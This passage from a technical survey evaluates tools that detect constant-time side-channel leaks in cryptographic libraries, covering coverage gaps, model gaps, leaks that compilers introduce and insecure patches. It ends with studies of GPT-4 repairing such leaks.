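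Microwalk reported neither branch because none of its 16 inputs produced a difference in the traces. This is expected with ordinary keys, because primes generated for keys of a given size normally have the same length and a valid key never triggers the early exit. ctgrind, which tracks dependence on the secret, found both branches in one run.

Geimer and colleagues judged these violations real but not exploitable, so Microwalk's failure to report them did no harm and saved the developer from investigating alerts that needed no repair. But Microwalk had not established that the branches were harmless. This is still a coverage gap, because a branch that revealed something valuable on equally unusual keys would have produced the same 16 identical traces.

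### An emulated processor in OpenSSL

The AES-GCM result has a different cause. GCM is a way of using AES that also detects tampering, using a function called GHASH. OpenSSL contains several versions of GHASH. One uses table lookups at secret-dependent positions, which can leak. Another uses the CLMUL multiplication instruction and is constant-time. OpenSSL checks which instructions the processor supports and picks a version to match, so on most modern machines it uses the CLMUL version.

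ctgrind runs programs inside Valgrind, which imitates a processor and lists only the instructions that Valgrind itself can handle. OpenSSL therefore chose the table-based version, and ctgrind reported 70 violations in it. The leaks were real, but Geimer and colleagues say that execution rarely reaches that code in practice.

The bigger problem is that ctgrind never checked the CLMUL code, which is the version most people use. It would have missed any leak there, even with more inputs. The immediate cause is that Valgrind cannot handle some instructions, but the effect is the same as that of a coverage gap.

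The other tools did little better on this operation. Binsec/Rel2 stopped when it reached AES instructions it did not support. Microwalk's eight reports were probably false alarms in the code that selects an implementation. Geimer and colleagues recommend that libraries let testers call each implementation directly, as OpenSSL already does for AES.

### Testing the tools on known vulnerabilities

Geimer and colleagues tested whether the tools could have caught vulnerabilities that people had discovered by hand. They took seven vulnerable functions from three publications and ran the tools on each function by itself and on the four larger operations that called them. A developer who does not already know about a flaw is more likely to test all of RSA key generation than one arithmetic routine inside it.

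In the next table, "found" means the tool reported the known vulnerability, "other" means it reported only different violations, and "none" means it reported nothing, sometimes because it crashed or ran out of time. dudect cannot locate leaks, so "insecure" means only that it detected a timing difference somewhere. The indented rows are the vulnerable functions inside each operation.

| Code under test | Binsec/Rel2 | Abacus | ctgrind | Microwalk | dudect |
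|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 signing, OpenSSL | "secure" | none | none | found | unknown |
| – curve multiplication | other | none | found | found | insecure |
| RSA key validation, MbedTLS | other | none | found | found | insecure |
| – greatest common divisor | other | none | other | found | insecure |
| – modular inversion | other | none | found | found | insecure |
| RSA key generation, OpenSSL | "secure" | none | none | found | unknown |
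| – greatest common divisor | found | none | other | found | insecure |
| – modular exponentiation | other | found | found | found | insecure |
| – modular inversion | other | none | found | found | insecure |
| ECDH decryption, Libgcrypt | other | none | found | other | insecure |
| – modular reduction | none | none | found | none | insecure |

Microwalk found the known vulnerability in nine of the eleven tests, ctgrind in seven, and Binsec/Rel2 and Abacus in one each. The total for ctgrind may be eight, because the conference slides also list a detection in OpenSSL's greatest common divisor function.

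So the tools could have found most of these vulnerabilities if somebody had run the right tool on the right code and read the whole report. Reading the whole report can be seriously difficult, though. For Libgcrypt's ECDH decryption, ctgrind listed 359 violations, including the known flaw. Most of ctgrind's alerts in these tests came from the routines for large numbers, and developers often know about those already.

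### What caused the misses

Gaps in the tools caused most of the failures. Geimer and colleagues suspect that unsupported vector instructions caused some of Abacus's crashes and also made it lose track of the secret. Abacus's developers had reported better results on RSA and ECDSA in their own paper. Geimer and colleagues disassembled the programs from that evaluation and found that at least the OpenSSL ones lacked the hand-written assembly code. Leaving it out would avoid the vector instructions that libraries now prefer.

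Binsec/Rel2's main problem was path explosion. Each branch can double the number of paths to explore, and functions such as the greatest common divisor contain loops with many branches, so the analysis did not finish within the one-hour limit.

Secrets that the program generates itself caused the most misleading results. RSA key generation starts without a key, so the tester has nothing to label as secret. In P-256 signing, the vulnerability leaks a random number that the program creates for each signature. Binsec/Rel2 classified both operations as secure, in 0.17 seconds for key generation, although both contained known vulnerabilities. The analysis checked for dependence on labelled data, and these secrets were unlabelled. Developers could add labels inside the library, but they generally don't want testing code there.

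Microwalk found both flaws, even though the paper's discussion says its tools cannot find vulnerabilities when the secret is internal. This is probably because Microwalk does not need the secret to be labeled. If the program draws a new random number on each run and its path depends on that number, the traces will differ between runs.

**A model gap** arises with implicit flows, in which a secret influences a value through a branch instead of a calculation. For example, a program might set r to 1 if a secret is large and to 0 otherwise. Because r isn't calculated from the secret, a simple taint tracker leaves it unlabelled, even though r reveals whether the secret is large. MbedTLS has a comparison function like this, and its greatest common divisor function branches on the result. ctgrind flagged the branch inside the comparison function but missed the one in the greatest common divisor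 function.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a detector ignores implicit flows. Geimer and colleagues argue that ignoring them gives developers a false sense of security, because developers then underestimate how much of the program leaks. Zhang and Barthe, in *CT-LLVM*, reply in effect that such an analysis can still be sound, because an implicit flow requires a branch on a secret, and a program with such a branch has already failed. Repairing the branch also removes the implicit flow. Their argument is right for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole program. It is less reassuring if a developer decides that the first branch is harmless and suppresses the warning, because the later leaks have no warnings of their own.

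Zhang and Barthe found a related weakness in ctgrind. Their test program reads a table entry at a secret index and then runs a loop whose condition depends on that entry. ctgrind flagged the lookup but not the loop, although both lines ran. As with Microwalk-CI, one round of repairs may not be enough.

Microwalk missed a vulnerability in Libgcrypt, an early exit in the modular reduction function. ctgrind found it in one run, and dudect detected a timing difference within half a second, over thousands of measurements. Microwalk's 16 runs showed no difference. The most plausible reason is that those runs never triggered the early exit, which would make sense if it occurs only for uncommon values.

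Most of the tools required 32-bit programs, so Geimer and colleagues compiled the libraries for 32-bit, with a separate 64-bit version for Microwalk. If a tool finds no leak in one version, that is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Randomness inside the program

In *A Comparative Evaluation of DATA and Microwalk for Detecting Constant-Time Violations*, Schneider, Fuchs and Lemke-Rust (2026) ran both tools on code from OpenSSL, LibTomCrypt and liboqs. Internal random numbers helped Microwalk find two vulnerabilities but also make its results harder to interpret.

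The results were reliable for symmetric ciphers, as in the 2023 study. For asymmetric schemes such as RSA, both tools reported many findings, which differed between the tools. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to the random numbers that the libraries generate internally. They changed the test setup so that the tester supplies those numbers, which made the results easier to compare.

This change lets the tester control a random number that had varied unnoticed, but the tester must then decide when to hold it constant. If it stays constant, any difference between traces must come from the key. But some random numbers are themselves secret, like the one in P-256 signing, and a test that never varies such a number cannot detect that it leaks. To check for both kinds of leak, the tester would have to hold the number constant in one set of runs and vary it in another.

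### Fifteen post-quantum signature schemes

In a larger comparison, *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 302 versions of 15 digital signature schemes. The schemes are candidates in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose new schemes that could withstand quantum computers. NIST also requires them to resist side channels. The study used Timecop (which works like ctgrind), Binsec/Rel2, dudect and RTLF, a newer statistical tool that lets the tester set the rate of false alarms.

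After checking a subset of the alerts by hand, they reported 26 issues to the developers. The developers fixed five, acknowledged ten without fixing them, rejected nine as not exploitable, and had not yet responded to the other two. No single tool accounted for all five fixes. Binsec/Rel2 reports led to the fixes in the schemes SNOVA, Preon and Mirath, and Timecop reports led to the two in LESS.

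Timecop and Binsec/Rel2 show a trade-off between precision and reach. Timecop raised 10,247 distinct alerts in the compiled programs, and Binsec/Rel2 raised 598. Adjonyo and colleagues examined 76 of Timecop's alerts and found that 67.1% were false, because the branch or address did not depend on the secret. None of the 24 Binsec/Rel2 alerts they examined was false.

One alert in the RYDE scheme was a false alarm, although Adjonyo and colleagues at first considered it genuine and the developers agreed. The Binsec/Rel2 result showed the mistake. In simplified form, the program sets the last bit of a secret byte to 1 and then branches on whether the byte is zero. The byte is never zero, so the branch always goes the same way.

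Timecop, however, got further through the code than Binsec/Rel2. The 76 alerts led to 25 real violations. Binsec/Rel2 had found twelve of them, and the other thirteen were in code it had not reached. It had half an hour for each version and never finished, because the queries to its solver became harder as the calculation went on, until the solver could no longer solve them in time. In SNOVA and CROSS, Binsec/Rel2 found a violation in some versions and missed it in others, although the versions share the source code that contains it. The versions where it missed the violation used larger parameters, so a developer who saw only the result for one of those would have had no sign of the flaw.

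Timecop did not check the operands of multiplications and divisions. Adjonyo and colleagues configured Binsec/Rel2 to check these as well as branches and addresses, and nearly half of the source code locations it flagged concerned only those operands. All five issues they reported in the MAYO scheme were multiplications, which the developers did not think could be exploited.

The setup also limited both tools. Timecop ran each program once. To make Binsec/Rel2 faster, Adjonyo and colleagues fixed the public data and treated only one byte of the key as secret. Both analyses therefore followed particular public inputs, so neither could be expected to find a leak that requires an unusual message. A static tool does not cover the inputs that a single run misses if the tester replaces unknown inputs with fixed ones.

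dudect, a statistical tool, usually compares a fixed secret with random ones. That could have caused false alarms here, because some of these schemes may take longer for certain public keys. Adjonyo and colleagues instead generated random keys and sorted them into two classes according to one bit. They ran separate comparisons for a bit near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the key, each with about 210,000 measurements. The test could miss a leak that depended on another bit or on an intermediate result. dudect gave no alert for LESS or Mirath, where the developers fixed three leaks.

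Testing every bit would create more chances of a false alarm, and correcting for that would make each test less sensitive. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend using Binsec/Rel2 first, then reviewing Timecop's alerts for the code Binsec/Rel2 did not reach. They suggest finishing with statistical tests to check for timing differences on real hardware that the other tools' models leave out.

### A platform that does not treat a pass as proof

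*CT-KAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar combination into one platform for post-quantum C code. The "KAT" stands for known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct answers and so cannot detect a timing leak.

CT-KAT first checks that the program compiles and passes its known-answer tests. It then uses Valgrind to track the secret, and repeats the analysis with different compilers and optimisation settings to help catch leaks that appear only in some builds. It also scans the resulting assembly code, which can reveal variable-time instructions that Valgrind does not check for. Testers can add timing measurements with dudect.

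The platform combines the results into one of nine verdicts. Lee and colleagues do not treat a pass as proof that code is constant-time. They call the policy for assigning verdicts "default-deny", a computer security term for withholding approval unless there is a positive reason to give it.

In a trial, CT-KAT classified an implementation of ML-KEM, a new standard for exchanging keys, as robust. It flagged a reproduction of KyberSlash, a leak through division, as a risk from variable-time instructions. It labeled two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, "accepted-variable-time" and labeled Falcon-512 "needs-analysis". The "needs-analysis" label is useful because a tool with only two verdicts would have to count an unresolved case as either safe or faulty.

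Checking more layers does not by itself test more inputs, so the Valgrind check could still miss a leak that occurs only on a rare message, under every compiler setting. The nine verdicts show the uncertainty, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

### Analyses that cover every path

Unlike a dynamic detector, CT-LLVM analyses all paths through a function, and it gives a proof only when it can do so reliably. It is a plug-in for LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. CT-LLVM examines the program after LLVM has translated the source code into an intermediate language, but before LLVM produces instructions for a particular processor.

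Compilers record where a program uses each value to help optimise code. CT-LLVM follows these records from a secret to everything computed from it. When the program stores a secret in memory, CT-LLVM uses another standard compiler analysis to find later loads that might read from the same place. If the analysis can't tell whether two addresses are the same, CT-LLVM's proof mode assumes they might be. This can cause false alarms but avoids losing track of the secret.

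Zhang and Barthe ran CT-LLVM on nine cryptographic libraries without telling it which inputs were secret, so it treated every function argument as potentially secret. On average, it could soundly analyse 36% of a library's functions and proved 61% of those constant-time, or about 22% of all functions. The share it could analyse ranged from 17% in s2n-tls, which relies heavily on other libraries, to 70% in BearSSL.

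The remaining functions are not necessarily faulty. Of those CT-LLVM could not analyse, 91% either jumped to an address chosen at run time or called a function whose code was in another file. Among the functions it did analyse, some failed only because CT-LLVM treated public data as secret. For example, one function in an implementation of Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based, compares two arrays and reveals their length, which is normally harmless.

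Zhang and Barthe examined each failure in the Kyber implementation. CT-LLVM proved 30 of the implementation's 41 functions constant-time in 5.5 seconds. Of the other eleven, five generate random numbers by discarding any outside a permitted range and trying again. The number of attempts varies, which breaks the usual constant-time policy, but Zhang and Barthe consider this acceptable under a probabilistic version of the policy. Four others contain an instruction that a compiler might later turn into a branch. Only one was a false alarm caused by uncertainty about memory addresses, and the last was the array comparison.

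Most detectors examine only the functions that someone chooses to test, which leaves a coverage gap whatever the test inputs are. Treating every argument as secret also reduces this gap. People often store keys in Base64, a text format, but decoding it is not itself cryptography, and according to Zhang and Barthe, nobody had analysed it with a constant-time tool until 2021. CT-LLVM found that the Base64 code in s2n-tls read a table at positions that depended on its input, and the maintainers fixed it.

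CT-LLVM's proofs apply to the intermediate language, not to the finished program. LLVM's select instruction chooses between two values, and a later stage of compilation may implement it with a branch. Zhang and Barthe therefore added an option to report every select instruction that depends on a secret. The option may flag code that compiles without a branch, but it covers the kinds of compiler-introduced leaks that researchers had identified in LLVM at the time.

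Decompiling a program can also remove a leak before the analysis begins. In *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) studied decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into a more readable form. They started with a compiled version of ML-KEM that branched on secret bits. The decompiler RetDec replaced the branch with an operation that selects a value without branching. CT-Verif, a sound analysis tool, then correctly accepted the decompiled program, which no longer had the leak. All five decompilers they tested removed leaks from at least some small examples.

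Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found the same weakness in the conversion steps inside CT-Verif and BinSec, the platform on which Binsec/Rel is built. A conversion might, for example, delete a load from memory because the program never uses the result. The program's output stays the same, but if the load's address depended on a secret, the deletion removes a leak from the version that the tool checks. For each tool, they constructed leaking programs that it accepted because its conversion had removed the leak. They say that these examples do not invalidate the tools' approach for real-world code. Still, a proof about a converted program applies to the original only if the conversion preserves the original's leaks.

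*SCOUT-CT* (Maier, Pasche and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gap between source code and compiled program by analysing the compiled program. It also addresses the false alarms that make sound tools tiring to use. The analysis approximates all possible runs and records where the approximation lost precision. If no such loss could have caused a reported leak, it marks the leak as confirmed, so a person needs to examine only the others.

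The tool detected all 98 leaks in its benchmark, which included real cryptographic code, and automatically confirmed 97 of them. Maier and colleagues also prove mathematically that the method is correct. This proof is better evidence about missed leaks than the perfect score, because a benchmark can only contain leaks that somebody already knows about. But the proof covers the constant-time model, not every physical effect, so it would not rule out leaks such as those through encrypted memory that Cipherfix addresses. A confirmed finding can also be a false alarm if it is in dead code, which no run can reach.

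SCOUT-CT is still a prototype. Its evaluation shows how easily a comparison between tools can go wrong. In July 2026, Maier and colleagues revised the paper to correct an error in their tests of Binsec/Rel, after its developers showed them how to configure it correctly.

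## Leaks that remained in released cryptographic libraries

Developers of cryptographic libraries have been patching side-channel leaks for two decades, and some of the patches did not work. *An Empirical Study Measuring In-The-Wild Cryptographic Microarchitectural Side-Channel Patches* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 165 side-channel patches from OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS and found that 25 were insecure.

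Researchers searched the libraries' change histories for phrases such as "constant time" and "cache attack" to find patches for leaks, then checked the results by hand. Of these patches, 74 came from OpenSSL, 57 from MbedTLS and 34 from WolfSSL. Developers wrote each patch to remove a known leak, and the new code was reviewed and tested, so the leaks that remained were in the code despite unusually close attention.

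Of the 25 insecure patches, 11 were incomplete, 13 closed a leak through the cache but opened one through encrypted memory, the kind that Cipherfix addresses, and one had both problems. WolfSSL had the highest share of insecure patches (11 of 34), followed by OpenSSL (10 of 74) and MbedTLS (4 of 57).

The total of 25 depends on a strict standard. Deng and colleagues call code secure only if it resists both kinds of leak, but researchers did not describe leaks through encrypted memory until 2021. One of the OpenSSL patches repaired a vulnerability from 2014, so its author could not have tested for those leaks. Thirteen of the 25 patches only opened a new kind of leak. The other 12, about 7% of the 165, failed to remove the leak they were meant to remove. Deng and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit the leaks they found.

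### How SideEval judges a patch

To check so many patches, Deng and colleagues built a tool called SideEval, which combines taint tracking with symbolic execution. It first runs the library on a test program with the key labelled as secret, and records which inputs to the patched function depend on the key. These inputs include values that the function loads from memory or receives from other functions.

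SideEval then lists all the secret-dependent branches and memory accesses in the function before and after the patch. It gives a warning if the patch added any.

Finally, it treats the secret inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to look for two secrets, i and i′, that would make the patched function behave differently. For a branch with condition C, there is a leak if the solver can satisfy

C(i) ≠ C(i′).

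For a memory access at address M, the condition is

M(i) >> L ≠ M(i′) >> L,

where ">> L" means dropping the last L binary digits. With L = 6, two addresses count as different only if they are in different cache lines of 64 bytes. With L = 2, they count as different if they are in different cache banks, which are smaller units of four bytes.

For encrypted memory, SideEval checks pairs of consecutive writes to the same address. It reports a leak if the two written values would be equal for some secrets and different for others, because someone who could see the encrypted memory would notice whether the second write changed it.

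SideEval can miss leaks because it follows each loop at most twice, and its first step works only if the test program reaches the patched function. Deng and colleagues also examined only one type of build, compiled with GCC for 64-bit Intel-compatible processors. The 140 patches that passed may therefore include others that are insecure.

### Seven years of repairs to one function

The WolfSSL function ecc_mulmod multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. WolfSSL's developers changed it five times between 2015 and 2022 to remove side channels. The table shows which leaks Deng and colleagues found in each version.

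| Version | Secret-dependent branch | Secret-dependent address | Leak through encrypted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | no |
| January 2015 | no | yes | no |
| September 2016 | no | yes | no |
| October 2020 | no | no | yes |
| December 2021 | no | no | yes |
| June 2022 | no | no | no |

The first repair replaced a secret-dependent choice between two branches with a secret-dependent choice between two memory addresses. The second left a memory access in place whose address depended on the secret. A detector for the ordinary constant-time policy could have exposed both failures if it ran the affected code.

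The same detector would not have found the leak in the 2020 version. By then the branches and addresses no longer depended on the secret, but the values written to memory still revealed something about it. The developers tried to fix this in 2021 by copying the values to a different location each time. However, the functions called next changed only one of the two values, and the other returned to its old location unchanged. Deng and colleagues say the 2022 version fixed the problem, although elsewhere in the paper they list the 2021 patch as unfixed.

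Another WolfSSL repair from September 2016 was a nearly complete fix for a function that raises a number to a secret power. The patch made the function's memory reads independent of the secret but left a nearby write whose address still depended on one bit of the key. That leak remained for seven years, until Deng and colleagues reported it and the developers fixed it.

### Retesting older detectors

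Deng and colleagues also ran older tools on the 25 insecure patches, which contained 12 cache leaks and 14 leaks through encrypted memory. The table shows the results for the cache leaks.

| Detector | Method | Cache leaks found, of 12 | Average time per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwalk | compares several traces | 9 | 17.5 minutes |
| CacheQL | compares several traces | 8 | 43.7 minutes |
| Abacus | analyses one trace symbolically | 8 | 89.7 minutes |
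| CaType | analyses one trace symbolically | 8 | 158.4 minutes |
| CacheD | analyses one trace symbolically | 6 | 164.9 minutes |

Two static tools, CacheS and CacheAudit, did not work because they could not handle some of the instructions in the code. CipherH, a detector for leaks through encrypted memory, found 9 of the 14 leaks. It missed the other five because they did not match any of the patterns it looks for.

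Deng and colleagues say the five working cache detectors missed leaks mainly because of limited coverage. All five examine only the paths that their test runs take, and some paths are hard to reach with ordinary inputs, such as one that the program takes only when the RSA base is 2.

The base is the number the program raises to a power. WolfSSL has a separate, faster routine for base 2. A randomly chosen 2,048-bit base has a one in 2^2048 chance of being 2, so running more random tests would make no practical difference. A tester who knew about the routine could reach it in one run by setting the base to 2. Deng and colleagues do not say how many of Microwalk's three misses had this cause.

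The 12 leaks were ones that SideEval had already found, so these results are not general detection rates. SideEval's score of 12 out of 12 is guaranteed, and the test excludes any leak that Microwalk could find but SideEval could not. SideEval also had the advantage of a specified function to examine, whereas the other tools analysed whole programs.

The sample is also small. Even if the 12 leaks had been chosen at random, finding nine would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 43% to 95%. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Abacus found 8 of the 12 leaks here but only one known vulnerability in the eleven tests by Geimer and colleagues, where it often crashed or failed to track the secret.

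### Leaks that compilers add

A user can end up with a program that leaks even when its developer followed the constant-time policy and tested the code thoroughly. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for leaks of this kind in eight cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, at several optimisation levels and for six types of processor, which produced 5,716 working programs. They compared eight traces for each cryptographic operation in each program.

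About 7.5% of the programs had at least one secret-dependent branch, and 6.4% had at least one secret-dependent memory access. Schneider, Lain and colleagues excluded leaks already known to be in the source code, and they attribute the rest to the compilers. The affected libraries were BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL* and Libsodium. HACL* came with a formal proof that its source code had no such leaks.

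One leak in HACL* came from a function that chooses between two numbers according to a secret bit. The source code avoids a branch by combining both numbers with a mask whose bits are all ones or all zeros. LLVM replaced this arithmetic with an equivalent select instruction, which it turned into a branch for some processors. For others, the compiled program used the secret bit to choose which address to load the number from. The function still returned the right answer in every case.

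The total of 13,341 issues is much higher than the number of separate flaws, because the same piece of code can appear in many builds and in several places within one program. In one Botan routine compiled for MIPS processors, the same issues appeared more than a hundred times in every experiment.

The study probably undercounts leaks in other respects. Eight traces can miss a rare path, and the tool skips the code between the point where traces diverge and the point where they rejoin. Schneider, Lain and colleagues also kept the message and the program's random numbers fixed, so they could not detect leaks that depend on either. OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS are not on the list of affected libraries, but this is weak evidence that compilers don't introduce leaks into them, because the researchers excluded code protected by blinding. In these three libraries, that includes RSA and the elliptic-curve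 operations on P-256.

In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) investigated which parts of the compiler introduced leaks. They compiled the same code with older and newer compilers and compared the leaks that Microwalk found. Version 18 of LLVM's C compiler added leaks to BearSSL's RSA and ECDSA code that version 12 did not. A developer who tested the library with the older version could have gotten a correct result that no longer applied after upgrading the compiler.

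Three optimisations contributed to the RSA leak. One moved a choice out of a loop and turned it into a branch, another changed the loop to process several numbers at once, and the third replaced a conditional move with a jump. Turning off the first, or the first two, still left a leak. But in the ECDSA code, two later optimisations could together restore the original constant-time arithmetic. So a developer can't always tell whether an optimisation is safe by considering it alone.

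Turning off the responsible optimisations removed every compiler-introduced leak that Microwalk had found in the constant-time code, and slowed BearSSL by 3.3% on average with LLVM. Geimer and Maurice ran Microwalk on sixteen random inputs per program. They acknowledge that it can miss leaks and that other optimisations may cause problems their benchmark did not reveal.

Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, combined several detectors in a system called DOCC. It runs an extended version of dudect first, then DATA and ctgrind, and finally Pitchfork, which uses symbolic execution. Each later stage examines only programs in which the earlier stages found no violation. In five libraries and the finalists of a NIST competition for lightweight cryptography, DOCC found 1,063 violations in 53 of 76 algorithms.

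Compilers caused only some of these leaks. Of 28 implementations of the lightweight cryptography finalists, 16 leaked with every compiler tested, often because the source code used secret values to choose which table entries to read. Whether another 11 leaked depended on the compiler or its settings. The remaining one, an implementation of Ascon, showed no leaks in any test, apart from what the experimenters judged to be a false alarm.

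A project's build options can also create a build gap, even when the compiler behaves as expected. OpenSSL has an option that leaves out its hand-written assembly code, which makes the library use a version of AES with secret-dependent table lookups. Gerlach and colleagues found that several projects used this option, including the web server nginx and the desktop wallet for the cryptocurrency Monero. Monero's developers removed the option. OpenSSL's developers acknowledged the finding but considered each project responsible for the choice.

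### Leaks outside a detector's model

*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes two timing vulnerabilities in implementations of Kyber, including its official reference code. The programs divided a secret number by a public constant, and the time a division takes can depend on its operands.

Detectors that check only branches and memory addresses would therefore miss KyberSlash even with perfect coverage, which makes it a model gap. The compiler study by Schneider, Lain and colleagues could not have found it either, because they did not check for variable-time instructions.

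Whether a tester finds the flaw also depends on the build. Brumley explains that programmers expected the compiler to replace the division with faster operations, such as a multiplication, but some compilers did not do so under certain settings. A tester whose tool checked for division could still have missed the flaw by examining a build in which the compiler had replaced the division. The same kind of flaw has since turned up elsewhere, including in a Rust implementation of ML-DSA in 2026.

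Developers can adapt detectors once somebody has identified a new kind of leak. They have extended Valgrind to warn when a variable-time instruction uses secret data, and CT-KAT scans assembly code for such instructions. Gerlach and colleagues instead changed the compiled program so that, before each variable-time instruction, it runs a few extra instructions whose branches and addresses depend on the same operands. An unmodified detector can then flag the extra instructions. With this change, DATA detected a secret-dependent shift in OpenSSL's code for the RC5 cipher. They left the method out of their main tests of the libraries because it was too slow.

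Brumley's survey shows that leakage models have long had gaps. A model from 2004–2005 classed secret-dependent branches as dangerous but allowed secret-dependent table lookups. Allowing the lookups made some sense for smart cards without caches, but on ordinary computers researchers soon used the cache to recover keys. Brumley concludes that every relaxation of the traditional constant-time model has eventually failed.

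In 2005, Intel contributed a defence to OpenSSL that spread a lookup table's data across cache lines, so that the program would access the same lines for every secret. The part of each line it accessed could still depend on the secret. Researchers later found that the processor's cache banks revealed this difference, and in 2016 OpenSSL changed the code to read every entry and keep only the one it needed.

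That repair protects better against the attack it was designed to stop, but according to Deng and colleagues, it opened a leak through encrypted memory, which its developers did not have in mind. The program goes through 32 entries and writes to a variable after each one, but the variable's value changes only at the entry the program needs. Somebody who could see the encrypted variable would learn all five bits of the secret position. In their analysis, watching the cache lines of the old version would have revealed only one bit.

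Automated repair tools can also remove one kind of leak but leave code exposed to another. Constantine rewrites programs to remove branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets. Deng and colleagues used it to repair ten vulnerable functions, and SideEval classified five of the results as insecure because they leaked through encrypted memory. Cipherfix, which targets that leak, left three of ten repaired functions insecure because its analysis did not track all of the secret data. Deng and colleagues also tried GPT-4, with mixed results.

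### Code outside the usual tests

Tests of a cryptographic routine often start with the key already in memory, so they skip the library code that reads the key from a file. Brumley found a leak in that code in both OpenSSL and BoringSSL.

The standard for elliptic-curve key files requires all private keys for a given curve to be the same number of bytes long, with zeros added at the front if the number is small. OpenSSL and BoringSSL also accept files without the extra zeros, and loading a shorter key takes less work. Brumley measured the loading time for keys of 33 different lengths. On average, one measurement revealed 0.003 bits of information about the length in OpenSSL and 0.61 bits in BoringSSL.

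Those figures come from a test with equal numbers of keys of each length, but about 255 in 256 randomly generated keys have the full length. If a tester included key loading but used sixteen random keys, all of them would have the full length about 94% of the time, and comparing their traces would show no difference in length. The usual tests leave out the loading code, and even if they included it, random keys would rarely reveal the leak.

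The leak also may not matter much, because the timing reveals only how many bytes the key occupies. Further measurements make an observer more certain of that number but reveal nothing else. Brumley knows of no exploit for the leak and sees little or no practical relevance in it.

BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the issue but declined to change the code. Rejecting the short files could stop existing keys from working, and their definition of constant-time code covers only fixed-width inputs. In a mailing-list discussion in October 2025, Gaynor argued that the length of a key was not confidential. Brumley replied that the code still wasn't constant-time under the model that researchers had used since 2004. They disagreed about which property the code should have, which a detector cannot determine.

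Other leaks in key loading have been more serious. Brumley describes earlier research on Base64 decoding in OpenSSL, MbedTLS, Botan, Mozilla's NSS and GNU Nettle. When these libraries loaded an RSA key, their decoders looked up table entries at positions that depended on the key, which could reveal part of it. Improving the RSA arithmetic could not have prevented this. BoringSSL made its decoder constant-time in 2017, before anyone published the attack.

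### Tools that developers did not run

A leak in a released library does not show that a detector missed it, because the library may never have been tested with one. *They're not that hard to mitigate* (Jancar et al., 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 cryptographic libraries. Most were interested in writing constant-time code but did not routinely use constant-time analysis tools. Obstacles included the time and expertise that the tools require.

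Fourné and colleagues then tested how hard the tools are to use. They recruited 24 advanced computer science students who knew C and had studied cryptography, including constant-time programming. The students learned to use a tool through tasks of increasing difficulty, then tried to analyse real libraries. The experiment covered six tools, including Timecop, dudect and Binsec/Rel.

All six tools had usability problems that prevented effective use. Participants struggled to install them, prepare programs for analysis and apply the tools to larger libraries. Experienced library developers might do better than students using a tool for the first time, but the earlier survey suggests they face similar obstacles. Fourné and colleagues also warn that users who filter out apparent false alarms may hide a real leak.

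The retest by Deng and colleagues supports this explanation for many of the cache leaks. Microwalk found nine of the twelve, so its limits cannot explain why those nine remained in released code. However, some of the insecure patches predate Microwalk's 2018 release, so their developers could not have used it. ctgrind had been available since 2010, but the retest did not include it.

Libsodium offers some evidence that regular testing helps. Its developers test it on more than 20 platforms, and Schneider, Lain and colleagues flagged only two issues in it, compared with thousands in Botan and HACL*. However, the researchers caution that Libsodium is also the smallest library in their study and supports the fewest cryptographic methods.

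Some known leaks remain because developers have decided not to treat them as security vulnerabilities. Since 2019, OpenSSL's security policy has excluded side-channel attacks that require access to the same physical machine, including most cache attacks. Its developers may still fix such a leak, but they don't issue a security advisory for it.

Running the existing tools more often would therefore expose many leaks, but would not have exposed all those described here. None of these studies systematically records which detectors the developers ran before each release, so we can't say what share of the leaks detectors missed and what share remained because no one had run a detector.

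## Experiments in grading and repairing AI-written code with security checks

Deng and colleagues examined 165 human repairs of side-channel leaks, then asked GPT-4 to repair the same leaks. Of GPT-4's patches, 63 did not compile, 52 fixed the leak and 50 left the code vulnerable, so about half of the patches that compiled still leaked. The researchers' analysis tool, SideEval, flagged only 25 of the 165 human patches as insecure.

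GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures describe an old model, and they may overstate its ability. Deng and colleagues note that 50 of the 52 successes involve leaks that developers had disclosed and fixed before December 2023, when the model's training data ends, so GPT-4 may have memorised the published repairs. But that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 165 cases are equally old. Most probably are, since the collection begins in 2005, so we might expect about 50 of the 52 successes to involve older leaks even without memorisation.

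### A patch that exchanged one leak for another

One of the failures was in the WolfSSL elliptic-curve function that developers took seven years to repair. The function goes through a secret number bit by bit, and the vulnerable version chose between two branches according to the current bit. GPT-4 removed the branch, so the program performs the same operations whether the bit is 0 or 1. However, the new code uses the bit to choose which array entry to read, so the memory address still reveals the bit.

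WolfSSL's developers made the same exchange when they first repaired this function in January 2015. GPT-4 may have learned the flawed repair from them or made the same mistake independently.

A check that covers only branches would accept this patch, but a trace comparison that also records addresses should reject it after two runs with random keys.

Two years before that study, Tol and Sunar (2023) had reported much better results for GPT-4 in *ZeroLeak*. They ran the model in a loop with Microwalk, which identified the line that leaked and how it leaked. On 17 short functions containing 18 leaks, GPT-4 repaired 17 of the leaks and GPT-3.5 repaired 11. A repair counted as successful if, within five attempts, the model produced a working function in which Microwalk found no leak.

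Tol and Sunar therefore used the same detector to guide the repairs and to judge whether they had succeeded. They acknowledge that Microwalk's false negatives limit their system, but their experiment could not measure those false negatives. We can't attribute the whole difference between the two studies to this, because Tol and Sunar's functions were much shorter than real library code, and SideEval also counts leaks through encrypted memory, which Microwalk does not check for.

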